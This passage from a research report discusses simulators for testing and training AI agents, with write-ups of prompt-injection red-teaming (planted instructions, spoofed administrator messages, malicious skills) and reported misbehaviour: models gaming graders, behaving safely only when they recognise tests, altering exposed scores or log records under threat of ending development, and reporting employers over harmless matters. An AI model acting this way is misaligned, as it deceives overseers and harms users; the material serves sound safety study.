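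The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, putting a coloured cloth behind the objects, adding soft toys as distractions or introducing an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built matching scenes with real props. For the strongest agent, the simulator correctly predicted that distractions would affect performance least and new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. The videos also showed why the agent failed, which gives engineers something specific to fix. For example, when told to put a pink brush into a bowl, the agent moved towards a more familiar banana.

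The simulated success rates were consistently too low, so a developer could use some real trials to work out a correction and apply it to later simulated results. This would work as long as the error stays the same for the next agent.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early study of the video simulator WorldGym, gives a reason to doubt that results in a simulator will predict what agents do in reality. It compared WorldGym with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that supplied the "true" success rates, so the results show how well one simulator predicted another. WorldGym had been trained partly on recordings of the agent under test. The researchers also tested versions of that agent with random noise added to their movements.

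| Agent and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Familiar agent, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Familiar agent, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Familiar agent, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model kept the order of the familiar agent's results across the four groups of tasks, and the order of the three noisy versions. But it was much worse at comparing the familiar agent with the noisy ones. The familiar agent's four scores average about 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The low-noise version hardly ever succeeded in LIBERO but scored 50% in the world model. The error margins are wide, so its 8-point lead may be chance, but the world model still failed to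 show that the familiar agent was far better. A correction based on the familiar agent's results would have increased the error by raising the low-noise version's score.

An agent changes constantly during development, and the version that most needs a safety test may be the one that behaves least like earlier versions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, makes this point about evaluation in world models generally. A simulator tuned on those earlier versions may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

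The later *WorldGym* paper compares success rates in simulation with those on real robots and reports that they correlate highly. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a third-party summary, gives the correlation as 0.78. If that figure is right, the simulated rates account for about 61% of the variation in the real ones (0.78²). This is useful for a first comparison of agents, but any one agent could still do much worse in reality than its simulated rate suggests.

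Other projects report higher correlations. *WorldEval* (2025) found a strong correlation in more than 1,000 real trials. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, by the video company Runway, reports a correlation of 0.986 and an MMRV of 0 for a subset of the agents tested. Runway is reporting on its own product, although it does state that the study covers rankings and not absolute success rates.

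*ProWorld* (2026) gives enough detail to show how much a high correlation can hide. Across 12 combinations of agent and task, its simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The best-fitting line was

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

with both rates in percent. By this line, an agent that succeeds in 10% of real trials would appear to succeed in about 19%. The line crosses the true values at about 58%, so the simulator tends to flatter weak agents and understate strong ones. An earlier version, whose training data lacked the added examples of failure, had a correlation of 0.93, which looks almost as good. But its line would turn a real 10% into about 26%.

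Examples of failure probably help because robot recordings often come from people demonstrating a task correctly. A model that has seen many successful grasps may show the cup rising even when the gripper has missed it. But *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that current designs struggle to capture what an action causes even when their data includes failures. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, similarly warn that a plausible prediction does not show that the model responds faithfully to the agent's actions.

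Simulator results also depend on how accurately the videos are graded. People scored the Veo videos, but larger studies tend to use a model. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which ran WorldGym's tests in five world models, first checked its automatic grader on 48 real robot episodes, half of them successes. The grader marked six of the 24 failures, a quarter, as successes and made no other errors. With that grader, an agent that fails 20% of the time would appear to fail only 15% of the time, even if the simulator made no mistakes.

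### Attacks on the simulator

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone could also cause them deliberately. A world model is a neural network and has the weaknesses of other neural networks. An attacker who can tamper with its training data might train it to predict that a certain harmful action has no bad consequences. If attackers can choose its inputs, they might find an image or a phrase that makes its predictions wrong.

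A text world model also takes whatever the agent writes as input. Suppose the agent adds a note to its refund request stating that the bank has already confirmed the payment. With no database to check, the world model might continue as if the note were true, and the agent would pass a test it should have failed. This can happen without a human attacker, since an agent that trains in the simulator may learn that such notes earn high scores.

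During the training of Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model graded the world model's predictions. The world model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. The team then based part of the reward on fixed rules that such phrases could not affect, and required an exact match wherever only one answer was right. This weakness emerged in ordinary training without anyone looking for it, so a determined attacker could presumably find others.

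### Failures too rare to measure

The correlations above mostly describe whether robots complete ordinary tasks, such as putting a toy into a bowl. Rare and severe failures matter more for safety, but they barely affect a success rate. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time even if one fails only by dropping the toy and the other sometimes hits a person's hand. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the "risk profile" among the things a simulator should preserve, but its main measure is still the correlation between real and simulated success rates.

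*WorldFailBench* (2026) comes closer by checking whether world models reproduce the type of failure and the stage at which it happens. It tested six of them on a real robot's attempts to sweep up trash and collect clothes, with four versions of the agent for each task. Which world model was most accurate depended on the task and the measure. For one, the error in the stage of failure was about twice as large for sweeping as for collecting clothes (0.83 against 0.40). Even for these fairly common failures, accuracy on one task was not a reliable sign of accuracy on the other.

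The Gemini Robotics Team at DeepMind looked for severe failures by generating scenes with hazards and watching what the simulated robot did. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is evidence that a video simulator can reveal a real danger before anyone gets hurt. But the team gives no failure rates for these scenes, so the results cannot show how many real dangers the simulator would miss or how many of the dangers it flags would not occur in reality.

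Measuring how well a simulator predicts rare failures would be very expensive. If an agent completes n real trials without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a single agent had completed all 1,600 of DeepMind's real trials without a serious failure, its rate could still be about 1 in 530. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real trials without a serious failure. A simulator can run that many episodes cheaply, but those episodes give a precise estimate only of the failure rate in simulation. The developer would still need about 30,000 real trials to check that estimate against reality.

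A simulator's inaccuracy matters much less when a developer uses it to find failures rather than count them. One confirmed accident with scissors, for example, is enough reason to change a robot, however inaccurate the simulator is in other ways. Developers can't confirm a clean record in the simulator in the same way.

One partial solution is to measure separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the agent fails in it. Suppose a hand lies next to the block in 1 of every 500 real tasks, and in the simulator the robot touches it in 5% of those cases. The predicted overall rate is then 1 in 10,000, but checking it doesn't require tens of thousands of real tasks. The company can use its records to estimate how often hands get in the way, and 300 real trials with a dummy hand should produce about 15 contacts, enough to check whether the simulator's 5% is roughly right. This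 method works only for dangerous situations people have already thought of.

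## What red-teaming in simulators finds, and what training on the findings does

Red-teaming means searching for conditions under which a system fails or does harm. Even an inaccurate simulator can be useful for this if someone confirms the failures in reality. The failure rates are harder to interpret because red-teamers choose the hardest cases they can find. An agent that fails 40% of their tests will not fail 40% of the time at work.

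A developer can respond to a failure by repairing the software around the agent or by training the agent on the attack that succeeded. In the earlier inequality, repairs add to D, the harm that testing averts, while training on attacks adds to S, the safety that developers gain by training in the environment. Evidence from 2026 suggests that S can be large, at least for prompt injection.

### Language models in the role of tools

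ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early way to test agents without building any software. GPT-4 read each tool's description and wrote the reply the tool would probably return, and another language model graded the episode. On 144 test cases with 36 high-stakes tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also have been failures in reality, which is high enough to be useful to a tester looking for leads to follow up.

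Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, also uses language models to make up the agent's environment as the test runs. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, an auditor model plays the user and makes up any tool responses, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried 111 of these descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. This result is a useful lead on how models react to a story that sounds like a scandal, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent in a real company would do the same.

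In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider Petri's environments too simple to represent the variety of real attackers. They instead spent about 16,000 hours of expert work building a test platform.

### Copies of fifty services

DTap contains working copies of more than 50 services and systems, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. The copies have their own databases and offer agents the same tools as the originals, with the same names and input formats. An automated red-teaming agent receives a malicious goal, such as getting customer records sent to an outsider, and has up to ten rounds to find an attack that works. It can place instructions in the user's request, in content the target agent reads, in the description of a tool or in a "skill", a saved set of instructions an agent can load. After each round, a grader checks the state of the environment,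 for example whether an unauthorised payment went through.

When the researchers simply asked agents to carry out the malicious goals, almost all refused. The attacks produced very different results. In the table, a hidden attack comes from a third party while an innocent user makes a legitimate request, and in a direct attack the user is the attacker.

| Agent software and model | Ordinary tasks completed | Hidden attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
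|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3% | 41.7% | 59.6% |

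GPT-5.2 appears in two rows. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, about a quarter fewer hidden attacks and a third fewer direct ones succeeded against it than in OpenAI's software, and it completed almost as many ordinary tasks. The researchers also found that agents in OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused. They suspect the software sends tool calls in batches, leaving the model little chance to reconsider between calls. An engineer can fix this kind of fault without training the model. Attacks hidden in skills succeeded 83.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with only 22.2% for those hidden in the content it read, so a company could start by controlling who can write its agents' skills.

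A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is too incompetent to do what the attacker wants, such as find and leak a customer database. In customer-records software, GPT-OSS-120B fell for 9.3% of hidden attacks, but it completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks.

The ranking of the agents is less trustworthy than the faults found in them. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had beaten an agent running on GPT-5.1 and replayed them against the others, so each rate shows how well attacks designed for one agent work on another. An attacker who tailored the attacks to Claude Code might beat it more often. The paper calls Claude Code the most robust of the agents, although OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against hidden attacks. Any expectation that the results will transfer to real services depends on how closely the copies match them, and the main results include no comparison with the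 live services.

DTap could also serve as a training environment because it is open source and has quick resets, parallel copies and automatic graders. An agent could learn office skills from its 2,806 ordinary tasks. Training on its 1,878 direct attacks could teach an agent to obey criminals if someone rewarded successful attacks instead of resistance.

### Surroundings that change as the attack goes on

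*OpenART Arena*, from a different team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked for failures that build up over long tasks. The user's task and the safety rules stay fixed while an automated attacker changes the agent's files, tools, memory or plans. After each run, the attacker sees the score and makes further changes to the environment, including whatever the last run left behind. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. The median scenario needs 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in DTap by the OpenART team's count.

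The attacker succeeded in 85.0% of cases across 75 combinations of 15 agents and five models. It can try repeatedly and aims for its best result over the whole budget, so 85.0% is not the chance that a single attack works. If each of ten independent attempts had a 17% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 84% of the time. The measure is still useful because real criminals can also try more than once, but it is not directly comparable with DTap's figures for fixed attacks.

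In the study, changing the whole environment beat changing only the instructions by 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points in simple scenarios and by more than 17 points in the most complex ones. Short tests may therefore miss many of the failures that would appear in long assignments. The choice of agent software explained 7.6% of the variation in attack success beyond what the model and its ordinary skill explained, which fits DTap's result for GPT-5.2.

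OpenART runs deployed agents in their own software, but their surroundings are simulated. People checked a sample of its graders and found 99.3% of them correct. This suggests that the scoring is reliable, but a grader can apply its rules correctly in a scenario that would never occur in a workplace.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), the user makes an ordinary request and leaves out something a sensible person would know. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete the only copy of a current project. The agent can find out which files have backups, but it has to think to check.

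The 205 scenarios include 56 about irreversible damage and 46 about privacy. A text file lists the objects in each scenario, the actions available and some hidden rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the environment by following the file. The actions come from Apple's Shortcuts, which automates tasks on iPhones. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models tested, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

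This figure comes from scenarios chosen to be hard, so it doesn't imply that the best agent would mishandle half of its users' requests. During construction, one model revised each scenario until another failed it. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one passed completely. The set therefore excludes the easy requests that probably make up most of an assistant's work, but the tasks that remain are possible, since some model completed each one. Two independent experts also checked that the unstated requirements were ones that users would generally share.

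The 56 scenarios about irreversible damage may be more useful to a developer than the overall score. A developer could use each one to identify a safeguard, such as a mandatory backup before deletion, that would be sensible even if the simulated phone were quite unrealistic.

### An attack that carried over to a real machine

A stronger check is to take an attack that works in a simulator and try it on the real system. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, did this at OpenAI with an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. They trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, and gave it a simulation of the vending agent and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

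GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. It achieved all three goals, mainly by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post about the same project, reports that the company disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested.

The experiment confirms that an attack practised in a simulator can work outside it. But it tested only one vending machine, and its simulation closely matched the real agent, whereas an outside criminal's simulation might be less accurate. An accurate simulator of somebody else's agent can help criminals practise a theft as well as help red-teamers find weaknesses.

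### Training on the attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator returns the full record of how the browser agent would react, and the attacker revises its attempt. In one case, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post doesn't report failure rates from before or after this training, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

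The GPT-Red project is much larger and reports results. OpenAI spent about as much computing power on training the attacker as on some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs after initial training. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a malicious goal such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defending agent and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
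3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defending agent continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must finish the original task, so it cannot earn a full score by refusing everything. Training the attacker against several defenders also helped, because an attacker with only one opponent tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

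Most of these environments began as tasks for making models more capable. The team took an existing task, such as searching the web or editing code, and gave the attacker control over one search result or file. Training environments can therefore also become tests, the reverse of the conversion described in earlier sections. A company with thousands of private capability tasks can turn them into safety exercises at modest extra cost, a benefit that people outside the company would not see.

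After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks to help train GPT-5.6, which was released in July 2026. One family of attacks imitates the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent mistakes someone else's text for something it has already worked out. GPT-5.6 resisted these attacks 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, an earlier model that had some training against injections but none against strong automated attackers.

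That comparison covers a kind of attack that OpenAI knew about and trained on. Wallace and colleagues also kept several kinds of material out of training:

- They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half.
- They left out one complete dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and kept the whole area of agentic coding out of training.
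- They let GPT-Red attack the finished model afresh in scenarios from an earlier public competition.
- They replayed the attacks that people had written for that competition.

GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test on the withheld attacks, datasets and area, and 89% in the best one. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's fresh attempts succeeded, and none of the human attacks did after a person corrected one grading error. GPT-Red was a strong attacker. In the same scenarios, it had found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

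These results are evidence that training on simulated attacks can protect an agent against some attacks it has never seen. It is less clear how much of the protection came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways and OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker on the models in between. A smaller controlled experiment helps isolate the attacker's effect. With the same kind of defender, training against attackers that kept learning improved the defender faster and by more than training against fixed attackers, even when the fixed attackers could query the defender and revise their attempts.

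OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. It also reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not decline and that it did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. If that is right, the agent became safer without becoming less useful. For the refund agent, a similar result would mean fewer payments to the gift card without more cases like attempt 8, in which the agent stopped work altogether.

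This kind of project also produces a dangerous model that is very good at attacking agents. OpenAI keeps its attacker, GPT-Red, separate from the models it releases. A company could therefore share the safer agent while withholding the attacker and the environments that produced it. Outsiders who want the same protection for their own agents would then have to build another attacker or trust OpenAI's model.

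### Robustness and capability from the same training

Safety training can improve more than safety, which makes these environments harder to judge. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) provide a way to compare the effect on safety with the other effects. They trained a small web agent (about four billion parameters) in a world model that predicts the next web page. The agent filled in forms, and pages could contain instructions to press a forbidden button or otherwise abandon the task.

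Training had two stages. In the first, one model generated ordinary tasks and was rewarded most when the agent succeeded in about half of its attempts. In the second, another model inserted an instruction into the page. This model was rewarded only when the agent completed the task without the instruction but failed with it, so it got no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The agent trained on a mix of new attacks, old attacks and ordinary tasks. The researchers also ran the second stage alone, starting from the untrained agent.

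| Training | Tasks completed without attack | With attackers from training | With an unseen attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 79.3% | 54.3% | not reported |
| Ordinary tasks, then attacks | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |
| Second stage only | 76.7% | 57.0% | not reported |

Practice on ordinary tasks made the agent better at finishing work under attack, even before its training included any planted instructions. This is partly because the study counts failures from ordinary mistakes as well as from obeying the attacker, so a more skilled agent looks more robust. The added skill might also help in a real shop, since a customer who wants a refund is unlikely to care which kind of error prevented it.

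The last row, where the agent skipped the first stage, matters more for the debate about dual use. This agent was almost as robust under attack as the one trained in both stages (57.0% against 57.5%) but gained much less ordinary skill. It completed 74% as many tasks under attack as without one, compared with 64% before training and 71% after both stages. This suggests that the mix of tasks gives a developer some control over how much capability comes with the protection, and that one worried about adding capability could skip the ordinary practice and keep nearly all of the protection. The evidence is thin, because each programme is a single training run and the researchers did not give them equal computing power.

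The unseen attacker was Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that was not used in training. After training, the agent's task completion rate against Kimi-K3 was 7.7 percentage points higher, a relative gain of about a third, but it still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Hashmi and colleagues compared only the untrained agent with agents from the second stage, and almost all of the gain was present after the first round of that stage. Some or all of it could therefore come from the earlier practice on ordinary tasks.

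The team checked the first stage in a real browser, where a program examined the submitted form. Training raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.4%, a gain of about 19 points, compared with about 4 in simulation. The world model had accepted badly formed commands that a browser rejects, and training made these commands less common. The simulator therefore made the agent look far more competent than it was, but understated how much training improved it. The team did not test the agent trained on attacks in the browser, so every robustness figure in the table comes from a language model's judgments of simulated pages. The study thus has better evidence for the gain in capability, which critics of such environments would count as a drawback, than for any gain in robustness.

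OpenAI kept its attacker private, but this team released its trained attackers, reasoning that developers need opponents that adapt to their defences. The released attackers are small models, and nobody has tested them on real websites. Releasing models of that size seems reasonable, but releasing something like GPT-Red would be much harder to justify.

### Agents that learn what a test looks like

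Training on a test can also teach an agent to pass it for the wrong reason. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined this in four environments with deliberate loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes during reinforcement learning without being told to. They learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score left exposed in the environment.

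The first of these can arise as follows. Suppose 80% of a refund agent's training episodes contain signs of a safety test, such as an odd company name, and the grader penalises any payment to a stranger. The other 20% look like normal business, and there the grader counts only completed refunds. Careful checks slow the agent down, so it completes 90% of those refunds with the checks and 95% without them. An agent that is always careful and one that is careful only when it sees signs of a test earn the same reward in the test-like episodes, but the selective agent earns more in the rest. Training will therefore favour the selective agent, even though nobody intended this.

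The paper found that ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved while a model was learning such a shortcut, so a developer who watched only those measures would miss the problem. Some shortcuts carried over to other tasks to a limited extent. They could also spread to another model trained to imitate the first, and several were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning. The loopholes were deliberate, so the experiments show what models can learn but not how often commercial training teaches it.

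Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, found harmful behaviour that the reward did not encourage. They trained eight small models to write code, which the training program then ran. They also gave the models background information, for example that a log file recorded their results and that poor results might end their development. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received only such information, it wrote at least one harmful program, such as one to alter the records, in 74.4% of the training runs. Llama was far from typical, as the next highest rate was 29.2% and the two lowest were 3.3% and 5.8%. The result is still a reason to isolate a training environment as carefully as a test, since an agent gets many more opportunities to do damage during training.

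Agents may also become better at recognising tests without being trained on safety tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental training run focused on capabilities. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, an increase that keeping a safety test out of training would not have prevented.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, a tester will measure a failure rate of 9.8%. At 20.6% recognition the measured rate falls to 7.9%, and at 90% it falls to 1%, although the agent's real-world behaviour has not changed. An increase of the size Apollo and OpenAI saw would distort this measurement only modestly. The rise in recognition is more worrying than its current level, and the distortion would be greater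 if agents recognised the most dangerous tests most easily.

In the same study, training OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly reduced covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that awareness of being tested made a model less likely to act covertly, so they could not rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement. A developer who sees a failure rate fall after training needs some way to separate real improvement from the effect of test awareness. Google's imitation of the web uses real site addresses for this reason. Testers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

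### Why a test used for training needs a replacement

An agent can overfit to the attacks in a test even if it never recognises that it is being tested. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason for building GPT-Red. They argue that collections of attacks by people or older systems are limited in size, and that models quickly learn their patterns while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Hashmi and colleagues cite two published defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, that failed in this way once attackers designed their injections against the trained model.

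Suppose a shop tests its refund agent with ten families of attack, and the agent initially falls for 30% of the attacks in each. The developer trains the agent on eight of the families, which reduces the failure rate to 1% on those eight and 20% on the other two. A test on the eight trained families now gives a failure rate of 1%, and a test on all ten gives 4.8%, but a thief who finds out which families still work will succeed 20% of the time. Only the 20% figure describes the shop's risk from a competent thief, and the developer can measure it only with attacks that weren't used in training.

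GPT-5.6 has a similar spread of results. According to OpenAI, it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack comes in the user's own message. On the withheld indirect attacks, datasets and area described above, it failed between 11% and almost 50% of the time. These tests differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of them. Even so, a company that published only the lowest failure rate would mislead its customers about how safe the agent is.

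"Unseen" attacks can differ from the training attacks in several ways. A new attack from the same attacker may still share that attacker's style. Testing in a new area of work shows whether the agent learned a general lesson, and testing against a different attacker, such as Kimi-K3, shows whether it learned to resist more than one opponent's habits. The hardest test uses an attacker that can study the trained agent and adapt to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports tests of defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks, including adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 after it was trained on injections. OpenAI's tests combined new scenarios with an adaptive attacker, but the model had been trained on attacks from that same attacker. Tests by an independent group with its own attacker would provide better evidence.

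When OpenAI reserved the stronger half of a set of attacks for testing, it gave up the chance to train GPT-5.6 on the attacks in that set that were most likely to succeed. A developer can use the reserved attacks to train its next model, and probably should, but will then need new attacks to test whether the training worked.

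## Experiments that use simulators to make agents more capable

The environments that make an agent safer can also make it more capable, and C in the earlier inequality stands for the harm from that added capability. Researchers can't measure this harm in an experiment, but they have measured how much training in simulators improves agents' performance on ordinary tasks. The gains range from zero to more than 40 percentage points and depend heavily on how carefully the simulated tasks were designed.

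### How a language model learned to imitate software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the most detailed account of the whole process. The Qwen team at Alibaba first trained a world model, then used it as the environment for training other agents. The world model learned from more than 10 million trajectories in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, Android phones and desktop computers. The team collected some of the trajectories on machines it set up for the purpose, and took others from public recordings of terminal sessions and the company's own records of agents at work. A company that runs many agents therefore collects much of the raw material for a simulator in the normal course of its work.

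The training had three stages:

1. The model read histories of actions and responses and learned to predict the next response. It also read material on law, medicine, finance and industrial control, because a simulated hospital system has to know some medicine. The team gave little weight to responses that merely repeated the agent's request, since predicting those teaches almost nothing about the environment.
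2. The model studied 7,094 worked examples that reason about what an action will do before giving the response. For each one, the team generated three candidates and kept the best, and it discarded the example if even the best was poor.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model predicted one response from each of about 92,000 further trajectories, and a grader scored the predictions. The team had first tried to use several moments from each trajectory, but training quickly collapsed because those moments shared so much history.

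Training on one kind of environment also improved the model's predictions for others. In a separate experiment, the team ran the third stage on terminal sessions alone, starting from a model with no earlier world-model training. Its score for predicting terminals rose by 14.2 points, and its scores for web search and software engineering rose by more than 11 points each. Learning how commands lead to errors and file changes apparently teaches a model something about software in general.

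### Training in 4,000 simulated workspaces

The team then tested whether agents could learn useful skills inside the world model. It started with a small pool of real trajectories from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles scheduling, email, coding and files. It extracted the user's request and the starting state, such as installed applications and folder contents, from each trajectory. It then varied these states, reworded the requests, changed their difficulty and combined them into longer jobs. This produced 4,000 simulated environments, each with written criteria for an automatic grader.

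An agent with 35 billion parameters practised in these environments, taking up to 50 turns per task, while the larger version of the world model (397 billion parameters) wrote the environments' responses. This training required no real mailbox or calendar. The table shows the results of this experiment and two others, on tool use and web search, in which the world model was also told to make the tasks harder.

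| Test | Before | After training in the simulator | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 | 4.3 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 | 7.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 | 12.3 |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 | 3.7 |
| WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 | 16.3 |
| WideSearch, larger agent | 70.1 | 74.0 | 3.9 |

The developer measured its own system in every row, and the Qwen team also created QwenClawBench. Outside groups made the other tests, which makes those gains somewhat more convincing, but independent researchers would still need to repeat the training to confirm them. The Claw-Eval result is also hard to assign to one side of the inequality because, according to Hu and colleagues, the test measures safety and robustness as well as task completion. Part of the 4.3-point gain could therefore be in safety.

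The quality of the simulator made a large difference. When the team replaced its world model with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, the same procedure raised the Claw-Eval score by only 1.3 points and lowered the QwenClawBench score by 0.1. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 50.8 on the team's test of simulated responses, while the dedicated world model had scored 58.7. Training can tolerate many errors in a simulator, but this comparison suggests that an agent learns very little when the simulator falls below some level of quality. An ordinary chatbot prompted to simulate an office is therefore unlikely to be much use for training.

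On WideSearch, training raised the smaller agent's score by 16.3 points and the larger agent's by 3.9. The larger agent had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because training closed about 25% of the smaller agent's gap to a perfect score and about 13% of the larger agent's. One pair of agents is weak evidence, but if the pattern held more widely, a published environment would help trailing developers more than leading ones.

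### Why a disturbance that reveals a weakness is a good lesson

The experiment on tool use closely resembles OccuBench, in which Hu and colleagues tested agents in simulated workplaces with hidden faults such as incomplete lists. OccuBench presented its simulators as a tool for evaluation rather than training. Two months later, *Qwen-AgentWorld* used the same type of disturbance to train agents. Its simulator returned incomplete results, split long answers over several pages, produced occasional errors and let batch operations fail partway. Nine of OccuBench's ten authors also co-wrote *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

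Both projects create a disturbance by adding written instructions to the simulating model's prompt, so a developer can reuse a test's instructions for training.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the refund agent normally succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Only about a third of its groups of eight attempts then contain both a success and a failure, and the agent learns nothing from the rest. Now the tester makes the simulator return only the first two of a customer's five orders, and the order in question is further down the list. If the agent's success rate falls to 60%, about 98% of groups contain both outcomes, so the share of groups it can learn from almost triples.

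It also directs the learning to the right step. Suppose the agent asks for the rest of the list and refunds the correct order in three of the eight attempts, but refunds one of the two orders on the screen in the other five. The agent asks for the rest of the list only in the successful attempts, so the update makes it more likely to do so again.

This requires that the task remain solvable. If the simulator hid the other three orders permanently, all eight attempts would fail and the agent would learn nothing. OccuBench's faults disappear when the agent tries again. This makes the environment useful for training as well as fair as a test, since an agent can't be blamed for missing information it had no way to obtain.

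The disturbances seem to have made the training more effective. MCPMark consists of 127 tasks with real tools such as databases and the note-taking service Notion, and a script checks the outcome of each. The agent scored 21.5% before training, 24.6% after training in an undisturbed simulation, and 33.8% after training in the controlled simulation with disturbances. On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, undisturbed training lowered the score slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%, and controlled training raised it to 36.1%.

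Besides adding faults, the written instructions specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state would count as success, based on other agents' successful attempts at tasks with real tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the poor result without these instructions to a simulator that had too little information to respond faithfully. The agent trained with the instructions therefore had a simulator that was both more accurate and more difficult, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. A useful further experiment would give the simulator the same background information in both conditions and add faults in only one.

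The gain on MCPMark is about 16 more tasks out of 127. If the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 23 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the agent attempted the same tasks before and after training. Even so, the 3-point gain from the undisturbed simulation could easily be due to chance. The agent gained 19 points on tasks with the Postgres database and about 18 on Notion, but nothing on GitHub, and it solved none of the tasks with the browser tool Playwright before or after training.

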